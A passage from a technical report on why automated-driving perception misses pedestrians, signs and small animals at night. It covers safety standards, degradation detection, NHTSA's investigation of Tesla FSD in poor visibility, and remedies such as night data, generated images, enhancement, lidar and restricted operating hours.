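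Waymo also has a public dashboard, which gives 170.7 million driverless miles to the end of 2025 and divides them by city. It does not divide them by lighting, so outsiders still lack the mileage figure they need to calculate a crash rate on unlit roads.

Less is public about Tesla. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe its "data engine" as an example of a common method, in which the operator finds wrong predictions in everyday driving, sends them to annotators, retrains the model and redeploys it. They say that Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. That figure doesn't show how many of those miles were on unlit roads or what the cars missed there. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its detection distances.

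According to the same paper, Waymo uses a model called a Critic to pick out poor driving from over 100 million driverless miles and feed it into a simulator. If the Critic relies on the same detections as the car, it can't flag a sign the car missed. Aurora, Momenta and Rivian have similar feedback loops. No operator appears to have published recall or miss rates by lighting, so outsiders can't tell how large the companies' day-night gaps are.

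### What the standards require

Two international standards cover much of this work. One of them, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. It defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In its example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the system's poor recognition is a "performance insufficiency".

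On the same reading, an unlit stop sign is a triggering condition and the model's low recall is the insufficiency. "Insufficiency" covers both limited sensor range and poor algorithms, so a developer can satisfy the definition without determining whether the cause is a lack of light or a lack of training data. If the developer never specified that the car must handle unlit signs, the standard treats that omission as a separate fault in the specification.

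Developers have to search for triggering conditions, evaluate known hazardous scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and monitor cars after release. The search can be qualitative or quantitative, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). Developers must also set validation targets and plan how to show they have met them. ISO gives the example of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours, but doesn't specify Y. By the rule of three, showing that hazardous events occur less than once per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without one.

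Wan (2025) says in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions. Testing a condition is more straightforward once someone has thought of it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes running the same scenario with and without the condition to find the level at which it starts to matter. For an unlit sign, a developer could reduce the sign's reflectivity in steps until the car failed to stop.

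*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a more basic objection about conditions that nobody has thought of. If rare triggering events are numerous enough, finding most of them may cost more than any company can afford, even when the system tests well on all the known ones.

The second standard, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with machine learning. ISO (2024) published it in December 2024 and has listed it for revision since February 2026. It sets out properties a dataset should have, including completeness and independence. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate a lack of completeness with a dataset that has no night images, for a car meant to drive at night. Their examples of a lack of independence include splitting successive video frames between the training and test sets.

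How strict this is in practice depends on how developers turn the properties into requirements. One sample requirement in the same paper is a test set of at least 2,200 frames. At 50 frames per encounter, 44 encounters would meet it, even if none were at night. A requirement for 300 different unlit signs, each recorded from at least 90 metres away, would be harder to meet but would give much better evidence of coverage.

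Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the standard to a system that detects stop signs. The developer first decides how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, then divides by the number of signs the car is likely to pass. If one miss is acceptable and the car passes 200 signs, it may miss 0.5% of them. Hawkins then accounts for braking distance and the number of frames the car needs, and requires the system to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

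A model that meets that requirement might miss an occasional frame of every sign, which would hardly matter. Or it might detect 19 signs in every frame and never detect the twentieth, which is unlit. It would then miss 5% of signs, ten times the limit in the example. The standard partly guards against this by requiring developers to identify and report any part of the input space where the model fails its requirements. But they will only discover that unlit signs are such a part if they score them separately.

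*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that, for Level 3 systems, nobody has translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for each component, although ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. If that is right, a figure such as 95% has no firm basis.

In Hawkins's example, the software may also reject overly dark images before they reach the detector, and the car can then switch to a safe state. If the operator leaves rejected images out of the test, night recall will rise even though the model finds no more signs. The operator should therefore report how many images the software rejects in each slice, and whether the car slowed or stopped after a rejection.

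## Can a driving system tell that it cannot see?

Degradation detection recognises when sensing is impaired, then warns the driver or limits the system. A simple form is software that rejects images that are too dark. The detection has to work while the car is moving, without ground truth to compare against. The hardest case is when the perception model detects nothing on a road where there is a pedestrian, because an undetected pedestrian has no confidence score for the software to check.

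### An uncertain detection or an empty road

In Müller and colleagues' headlamp simulation, the detector's confidence in the pedestrian averaged 0.05 under low beams. A score of 0.35 or 0.45 would have marked the detection as uncertain, and a cautious planner could have slowed down and waited for another frame. But 0.05 is close to what a detector might give bare asphalt. The invented scores below show the problem:

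| Scene | Highest pedestrian score | Result at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road by day | 0.03 | No pedestrian |
| Faint outline of a pedestrian at night | 0.35 | No pedestrian |
| Pedestrian at night who leaves no trace in the image | 0.03 | No pedestrian |

Software that looks for middling scores can flag the faint outline, but it can't distinguish the invisible pedestrian from the empty road without a measure of how well the camera covered each part of the scene. One solution is to divide the road into occupied, free and unobserved areas. If the planner treats unobserved areas as possibly occupied, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can observe. Under the earlier braking assumptions, 40 metres of observed road would limit it to about 69 km/h.

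### Measuring image quality

The runtime checks that need the least computation measure the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness, the share of overexposed pixels, and the camera's exposure time. They can reveal a dirty lens or glare even when the perception model's output looks normal.

An unlit road is harder to judge because much of the image is always dark. Even the best headlamp in Hoffmann and colleagues' simulation left almost half of the safety-relevant area too dark for the camera. A check that required good image quality everywhere would therefore raise an alarm all night. A map of where the image is good enough would be more useful to the planner.

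Image quality also doesn't show whether a given model can use the image. Retraining cut Pedestron's night miss rate from 20% to 14%, but the test images would have scored the same on any quality measure before and after. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash had a similar limitation, since its camera module detected no blockage or fault while the camera reported no threat.

### Calibrated confidence

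A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.70 are correct. Engineers often correct the scores with temperature scaling, which converts the network's raw output z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Temperature scaling divides a detector's raw output by a number, T, before converting it to a score. A raw output of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90 with T = 1 and 0.75 with T = 2. Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best match how often the detections are correct on labelled images. If those images were all taken in daytime, the scores may be wrong at night. The correction also keeps the boxes in the same order, so a reflection that scored higher than a pedestrian still does.

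Müller and colleagues' result shows that a low score may reveal little about whether a pedestrian is present. An average score of 0.05, read as a probability, suggests a pedestrian in one case out of 20, but there was a pedestrian in the lane at all 26 car positions. This doesn't prove that the detector was badly calibrated for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose a scene with a pedestrian in it.

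A perfectly calibrated detector can still miss people. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present and a detector outputs 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.90, of which 45 are correct. The scores are perfectly calibrated because 90% of the boxes are correct, but the detector has missed 55 people.

The car also needs to respond sensibly to low confidence. In Philadelphia, low confidence kept Ford's system from braking, but the system could also have treated it as a reason to slow down earlier or alert the driver.

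### Recognising unfamiliar images

Another check compares each new image with the training data. Software takes the image's features x from a neural network and calculates their distance from the training average μ, allowing for the normal spread Σ:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If an image is more than a chosen distance from the training data, the system treats it as unfamiliar. Night images can stand out clearly by a related measure, as George and colleagues' day and night images were about six times as far apart as two sets of real night images. But they compared whole collections, and a car has to judge one frame or a few, which is harder.

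How unfamiliar an image is does not reliably show whether a model will miss something in it. Dusk looks different from day, yet PETR's detection score on the DrivIng route barely changed, so an alarm triggered by unfamiliar images might go off unnecessarily at dusk. Once a model has trained on night images, a dark road counts as familiar. If a sign on that road reflects no light, the frame will resemble thousands of others that had no sign in them. Even a visible sign may be only 9 pixels wide, too small to change the features of the whole image much.

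### Comparing sensors and models

A system can also run two models, or compare the camera with another sensor, and treat disagreement as a warning. The value of this depends on whether both miss the same things. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 pedestrians:

| | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only model A misses | 9 | 2 |
| Only model B misses | 9 | 2 |
| Both miss | 1 | 8 |
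| Share of A's misses that B reveals | 90% | 20% |

Two models that learned from the same daytime images are probably closer to the second column. After night retraining, Pedestron and YOLO had the same miss rate on the "Reasonable" subset, but George and colleagues don't report whether both models missed the same people. The usefulness of comparing the models depends on how much their misses overlap.

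A different type of sensor should miss fewer of the things the camera misses. UP-Fuse estimates how reliable the camera is, which let it avoid the night-time losses of other systems that combine camera and lidar. But it scored only 0.1% above its lidar-only version, so the camera added almost nothing. A car with only cameras can't fall back on lidar in this way.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

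Tesla's FSD uses only cameras, and the US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether it detects when they are impaired. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after Teslas with FSD engaged entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

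On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more recent incidents that may be related. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) describes the alleged defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. The current definition is narrower: a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this definition, FSD could miss a car in fog without having the alleged defect, provided it had warned the driver in time.

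In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar conditions, where FSD again did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency says the data "raise concerns" but does not conclude that the defect exists.

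Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began removing radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine may be too low.

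### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026. It wants FSD's maximum detection distance, maximum classification distance and accuracy in measuring relative speed, each in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must specify the severity, for example by giving the density of the fog. If Tesla doesn't have these measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions.

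The agency also wants to know how long FSD takes, in each kind of poor visibility, to recognise the condition, alert the driver and disengage. If a car at 30 m/s takes one second to recognise fog and the driver takes two seconds to respond to the alert, the car travels 90 metres before it starts braking. It needs another 75 metres to stop, or 165 in all. If the driver and cameras can see only 100 metres through the fog, an alert triggered by a stopped car coming into view is too late, so the system has to respond to the fog itself.

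NHTSA also asks about "regressions", a metric that Tesla often uses in internal documents about performance relevant to degradation detection. It requests the current definition, any earlier ones, and comparisons between versions of the system, including tests from before and after Tesla removed radar. In ordinary software engineering, a regression is something that worked in one version and fails in the next. If Tesla uses the word in that sense, the count could be low even when a weakness persists. Suppose an old version fails in 40 of 100 foggy scenes, and a new one fails in 38, including three that the old version handled. That counts as only three regressions, although the new version fails almost as often as the old one.

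Two of Tesla's functions for recognising poor visibility, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", appear to be trained models. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test data contain, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses they produced. Like the perception model it monitors, a trained detector of poor visibility can have too few training examples of some conditions.

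Because poor visibility is uncommon, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose visibility is poor for 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving. A check that catches 90 of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others would raise 288 alarms, of which only 31% would be correct. Drivers might start to ignore them, which gives a manufacturer a reason to raise the threshold or soften the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and what Tesla did to study the effect on drivers. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether misses increased as a result.

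### How far the investigation covers darkness

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources that prevent FSD from classifying objects or the path ahead. It adds in a footnote that a vehicle may clear some conditions, such as general rain and darkness, with its wipers and headlights, so the list of conditions for detection distances does not include night.

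The investigation is therefore evidence about whether FSD recognises its own limits, but it contains no finding about darkness itself. According to the footnote, headlights may clear darkness, but this doesn't establish that they are sufficient. In the FHWA tests, low beams revealed a tyre tread too late for a car at motorway speed to stop. Fog at night or glare from oncoming headlamps could still fit the agency's definition, but its summaries of the nine crashes don't give the time of day. NHTSA asks for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by light or visibility, so the answers won't be enough to calculate crash rates for darkness or poor visibility.

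Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that small animals on dark roads are hard to identify, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Darkness can also weaken the check on the driver, because the cabin camera's monitoring won't activate in poor lighting. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* attributes this limit to Tesla's manual.

The same article describes a crash in Fairfield, California, just before midnight on 13 October 2026. A Tesla entered a closed section of freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene, so a lack of light does not obviously explain the crash.

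### Photon counting and the case against radar

Tesla's main technical answer is its statement on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The notice that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites this statement.

The name suggests that the network receives raw pixel readings, before they are processed into a viewable picture. Using raw readings could preserve faint detail. Suppose a pixel holds up to 10,000 electrons and the processing divides that range into 256 equal steps of about 39 electrons. Pixels with 10 and 12 electrons both become zero, and averaging cannot recover the difference. With 4,096 steps of about 2.4 electrons, averaging over a large patch could reveal it. Ordinary cameras use finer steps for dark tones, so the real gain would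 be smaller.

Raw readings can't restore detail in a pixel that is already full, or remove the random noise from light scattered in the lens. So "eliminates" is too strong for severe glare, though the method may well help in milder cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for its view on whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the failsafes' thresholds for photon counting. This matters because a failsafe tuned on one kind of image may behave differently on another.

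Musk argues that radar made perception worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports private messages in which Musk accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on vision alone, but said that none existed when Tesla decided to drop radar. The article's writer replied that high-resolution radar did exist at the time.

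Adding a poor second sensor can lower accuracy, as adding a camera to lidar did at night in *T360Fusion*. But even a sensor that adds little to detection can help reveal that the cameras are impaired, and Tesla gave up that check when it removed radar. An internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" may address this. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and wants all the related material. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches what cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown.

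### Tesla's response since July 2026

Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the questions on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", regressions and the individual crashes. Tesla still had to provide the detection distances by 12 August.

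Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers, and much of the material may stay private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. Tesla asked for similar treatment of a presentation on photon counting in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). Another answer that summer has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it, as NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records.

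The engineering analysis still appears to be open. A Digital Trends article written after the October crash in Fairfield describes it as ongoing and mentions no recall or closure.

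## What narrows the gap, and by how much?

Recognising poor visibility lets a car slow down or warn its driver, but it doesn't help the car see a pedestrian. Developers who want fewer misses at night have several remedies:

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| More real night data | Adds conditions that were scarce in training | Finding and labelling the images | Objects that leave no trace in the image |
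| Generated night images | Reuses daytime labels | Computing, and checking for errors | Details the generator never learned, such as which signs have worn sheeting |
| Low-light enhancement | Makes night images resemble daytime ones | Extra processing for every frame | Light that the camera never collected |
| Adaptation while driving | Adjusts or switches the model as conditions change | Computing in the car, and harder testing | Objects that every version of the model misses |
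| Another type of sensor | Adds a signal that doesn't need visible light | Hardware and calibration | Printed text on signs |
| Restricted operation | Keeps the car out of conditions it handles badly | Lost service | The perception model itself |

Researchers have tested these remedies on different tasks and with different metrics, so a 5-point gain from one isn't necessarily a bigger improvement than a 3-point gain from another.

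### Choosing which images to label

Real night images are the most direct remedy, but labelling is slow and most night frames contain nothing new. Active learning uses the model itself to choose the images:

1. Engineers train a model on the images they have already labelled.
2. They run it on a much larger unlabelled collection and score each image by how uncertain the model is.
3. They select the highest-scoring images, leaving out near-duplicates such as successive frames.
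4. Annotators label the selection, and the engineers retrain the model with it.
5. The engineers test the new model on a separate, randomly chosen set of night images, then repeat the process.

One common way to score an image is to train several copies of the model from different random starting points and see whether they agree. If copy i gives a probability pᵢ that a pedestrian is present, and p̄ is the average, then:

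score = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a probability of 0.5. Here are three invented cases:

| Situation | Copy A | Copy B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copies disagree | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Both are unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both find nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

Disagreement between the two copies suggests that the training data are not enough to determine what such pixels show, so labeling the image should help. If both copies are equally unsure, the image itself may be ambiguous, and a label may add little. If both find nothing, the road may be empty or both may have missed a pedestrian, but the score gives the image no priority in either case.

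Active learning therefore works best for things the model already partly recognises. The Indian sign detectors trained only on daytime images found almost nothing at night, so their uncertainty would probably have been a poor guide to which images contained signs. The first batch of night images has to be chosen another way, such as by random sampling.

NVIDIA tested active learning on night images of pedestrians and cyclists in 2020. It reported that the images its system selected improved detection more than images people picked by hand.

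### Getting rare images from a fleet

A fleet can't upload everything its cameras record, so engineers install triggers, small programs that save a clip when a chosen condition occurs. For unlit signs, a useful trigger saves a clip when the map lists a sign but the system detects none in the camera images. The saved clips then go through the cycle of labelling, retraining and redeployment described earlier, and engineers usually revise the trigger each time.

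Suppose a fleet passes a million signs, of which 100 are of a rare unlit type. A trigger saves clips of 80 of them, along with 1% of the other signs, or about 10,000 clips. Fewer than 1% of the saved clips show the rare sign, but the same number of random clips would contain only about one. Cutting the trigger's false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the rare sign's share of saved clips to about 7%.

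Drivers can also trigger a clip by taking over, but the reasons they give may be unreliable. In FSD version 14, Tesla asked drivers to choose a reason for each takeover from a menu: parking, navigation, critical or other. The menu stayed on screen until they answered, and many owners were so annoyed that they always chose "critical", according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Tesla dropped the menu in version 15.

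Suppose 50 of 1,000 takeovers are actually critical, and drivers label all 50 correctly but also mark 30% of the other 950 as critical. Only about 15% of the clips labelled critical would then show a critical takeover. Engineers could still use the clips, but annotators would have to sort them first.

A fairly small number of the right images can make a large difference. In *IAF-Net*, Wang and colleagues trained a network to outline the road in night images from nuScenes. Its MaxF, the best balance of precision and recall at any threshold, was 92.9% with 40% of the 3,182 training images and 96.1% with all of them. In the smaller experiment, all the team's additions to a basic design raised the score by only 1.3 points. The extra 1,900 images appear to have helped more than the design changes, although the team warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

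Tesla has also used training data from outside its fleet. Its release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a vision network trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla claims better detection of road signs and small animals and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The notes don't define a critical intervention or give separate results for night, so the claimed improvements can't be compared with the measured gains in this section.

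### Turning daytime images into night ones

Generated images save labelling. Xu used CycleGAN, software that learns to translate between two collections of images without needing matched pairs. One network, G, turns day into night, and another, F, turns night into day. Two more networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training adjusts G and F until that becomes difficult. To preserve the scene, training also compares each daytime image x with the version that has gone to night and back:

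cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x|

A pedestrian only a few pixels wide adds almost nothing to that average, so the generator can blur or remove one with little penalty. George and colleagues reduced this risk by penalizing their generator for losing pedestrians.

Xu added generated night images to each of the five BDD100K training sets described earlier. The scores are mAP@50 on real night images:

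| Real night images in training | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% | 2.1 |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% | 0.2 |

When the training set had no labelled real night images, adding generated ones recovered 6.1 of the 13.7 points separating the all-day training set from the evenly mixed one, compared with 10.1 points from adding 5,000 real night images. The generator had learned from 4,386 real night images, so the 6.1-point gain doesn't show what a developer could do with no night data at all. However, those images didn't need labels. With 10,000 real night images plus generated ones, the detector matched its score with 20,000 real ones, which would halve the number of night images that need labelling.

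As before, the last few gains are small enough to be partly chance. Xu doesn't say how many generated images each set contained. If they were added to the original 40,000, the detector trained on more images as well as different ones.

The images were also imperfect, and one had green noise across the sky. Xu tested whether the training images still differed from the real night images and found that the average p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.15. With samples of 1,000 images, the test no longer detected a clear difference, but the two sets may still have differed.

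George and colleagues' translated images also helped on real European streets, and fully simulated scenes improved night detection in Xie and colleagues' construction-zone study.

Simulated darkness can be too easy. *IAF-Net* scored 97.2% on clear nights in the CARLA simulator and 96.7% on sunny days, probably because the simulated road stood out more clearly from its surroundings at night. A developer who tested only in that simulator would find no day-night gap.

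### Brightening the image

Low-light enhancement changes the image before it reaches the detector and leaves the detector itself unchanged. *DarkDriving* compares several enhancement networks, including SNR-Aware, which was described earlier. The table shows how closely the output of three of them matched the corresponding daytime images and how car detection changed. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures similarity to the daytime image, and each 10-decibel increase means a tenfold reduction in squared error. The last two columns give average precision.

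| Enhancement | PSNR | General detector | Detector tuned on daytime images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 dB | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| LLFormer | 23.0 dB | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 23.7 dB | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| SNR-Aware | 28.6 dB | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Retinexformer cut the squared error about fiftyfold, but the general detector's score fell by almost half. The error is an average over the whole image, so it mostly reflects large areas such as sky and road. A method can get those areas right while smoothing away the edges of a distant car. Five of the six methods that Wang and colleagues tested with the general detector lowered its score.

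The 0.550 may be too high because many test images were nearly identical to training images. The team also tried SNR-Aware on nuScenes, which avoids that problem. They trained the enhancer on DarkDriving, then on daytime nuScenes images and artificially darkened copies of them. At night, it raised a camera-only detector's average precision from 0.134 to 0.148 and a camera-and-radar detector's from 0.435 to 0.481. These gains are much smaller, although the team enhanced images from only the front camera, one of six.

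Another method, LightTheNight, reached 0.176 and 0.485 on the same test. But it also increased the camera-only detector's orientation error from 0.957 to 1.108. Misjudging which way a car is facing could be a serious problem for a planner.

Enhancement can't add information about the scene that wasn't in the original pixels, except by guessing from other images. A detector trained on night images could learn to make the same adjustments, but the DarkDriving tests don't include one. In *IAF-Net*, where the network was trained on night images, removing the built-in enhancement step lowered the score by only 0.36 points. Enhancement is therefore probably most useful to a developer who can't retrain the detector.

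### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself during driving, without labels. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*, used two copies of a detector, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher's detections in each new frame serve as the correct answers for the student, whose parameters change to match them. The teacher's parameters then move very slightly towards the student's:

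teacher ← 0.9999 × teacher + 0.0001 × student

Because there are no labels, errors can reinforce themselves. If the teacher misses a pedestrian, the student learns to label those pixels as background. To limit this drift, the method resets a random 10% of the student's parameters to their original values.

Jeon and colleagues thought the change from day to night was too large for gradual adaptation. They trained a classifier to recognise frames shot at night, dawn or dusk, and sent those frames to a separate detector fine-tuned on artificially darkened daytime images. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time, so about one frame in 18 went to the wrong detector.

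On SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, the classifier and night detector together raised average precision by 0.4 points. The full method, which also combined several detectors and adjusted the contrast of hazy frames, raised it from 47.1% to 49.4%. The baseline detector already used adaptation, so these figures don't measure the gain from adaptation itself.

The scores also combine all conditions. If a third of the frames were at night and the whole 0.4-point gain came from them, the improvement at night would be about 1.2 points, which is still modest. The study also did not include tests of the method on real roads.

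Engineers can test the night detector thoroughly before release because it doesn't change afterward. The adapting pair keeps changing, so it may no longer behave like the version they approved.

### Adding a sensor

Of these remedies, only an extra sensor can supply a signal where the camera records none, which helps explain the large night-time gain from lidar in *DepthVision*.

*IAF-Net* compares methods for finding the road at night. The four camera-only methods scored between 92.4% and 93.5%, and the three that also used the orientation of surfaces, calculated from depth maps, scored between 95.5% and 96.1%. The best method with depth fell 3.9 points short of 100%, a gap 40% smaller than the best camera-only method's 6.5 points. However, Wang and colleagues generated the correct answers from lidar. The depth maps probably came from lidar too, since nuScenes has no depth camera. If so,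 the shared source may favour the methods that use depth.

The evidence for thermal cameras is weaker. They helped human drivers find a pedestrian dressed in black, but adding one to lidar slightly lowered the night score in *T360Fusion*.

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether cars need lidar and radar. Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and has argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because readings from different sensors can conflict. In October 2026, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, he claimed that cameras can see very well in the dark when the AI counts photons. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argues that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early" as developers add data and training. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

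Contradictions between sensors are a problem. In several tests, systems that combined a camera with lidar did worse at night than lidar alone. Better design can reduce the problem, as in *IAF-Net*, which gives the camera less weight in dark scenes. Removing that function lowered its performance by 0.7 points.

The pets that prompted Musk's remark are a good test of both positions. Suppose a kitten 30 centimetres long and 15 centimetres tall is 40 metres away, in the dark conditions of the earlier photon example. At 20 pixels per degree, it covers about 37 pixels. If it is 20% brighter than the road, averaging those pixels makes the difference about 2.8 times the noise, so a good detector might find it. If it is only 5% brighter, the difference is 0.7 times the noise. Combining ten frames could raise that to 2.2, but at ten frames a second, a car going 50 km/h would travel 14 metres while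 collecting them. Careful processing of raw pixels can therefore help a great deal, but not if the kitten and the road are almost equally bright.

*Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) argues that lidar and radar solve the problem. *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026) says these sensors could certainly detect a kitten of any shade. That depends on the sensor. A lidar with a resolution of 0.1° would put about nine points on this kitten, but one with 0.4° would often put none. Tangermann also notes that stray cats remain a problem for Waymo. A Waymo car killed a tabby called KitKat in 2025.

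Cost is a weaker objection to lidar than it was. Potter reports that the carmaker Rivian says lidar now costs a few hundred dollars per vehicle. Developers also have to calibrate the sensor, label its data and retrain their models. As for Dolgov's claim, neither company appears to have published a comparison showing how night-time misses fall with more data for camera-only and multi-sensor systems.

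### Restricting when cars operate

An operator can also keep its cars off the road when they perform badly. Tesla's robotaxi hours in Austin changed several times:

| From | Service hours |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 6 a.m. to midnight |
| Before the August 2026 cut | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. |
| August 2026 | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
| 3 October 2026 | 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. |
| Later in October 2026 | 6 a.m. to midnight |
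| 11 November 2026 | All day and night |

Tesla gave no official reason for the August cut, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. When Musk announced the move to 11 p.m., he said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac.

That explanation doesn't fit the hours very well. Tangermann points out that sunset in Austin was just after 7 p.m. at the time, so the road was no darker at 11 p.m. than at 10 p.m. A fixed closing time also allows more driving in the dark as the days get shorter. With a 10 p.m. cutoff, the cars drove for less than two hours after sunset in mid-August but nearly three in early October. A limit based on light levels or street lighting would match the risk more closely.

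Fleet size may also have influenced the extension to 11 p.m., which TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin* links to the arrival of more than 100 new Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis. Pets could still have been a concern, since each extra hour exposes the cars to more of them.

Tesla then announced that its robotaxis would run around the clock in every city it serves. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026) counts eight such cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla didn't say how many cars would run at night or whether all of them would run without staff on board. Since 11 November, Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have driven all night with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

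In September, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had said that the next part of version 15 would make 24-hour service possible. The software may well have improved, but the longer hours show only that Tesla considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company doesn't appear to have published how often its cars missed small animals before and after the change.

Tesla's safety record is not yet enough to answer the question either. Its October report lists no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). By the rule of three, that is still consistent with roughly one injury per million miles. All of those miles came before the all-night service began, and Tesla restricted commercial rides to low-speed streets within a limited area.

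Waymo has run all night in San Francisco and other cities for several years, according to the same Chinese commentary. Its low crash rate late at night is much stronger evidence that a driverless fleet can operate safely in the dark. But that rate doesn't show how much lidar and radar contribute, because Waymo also has different software, detailed maps and far more driverless experience.

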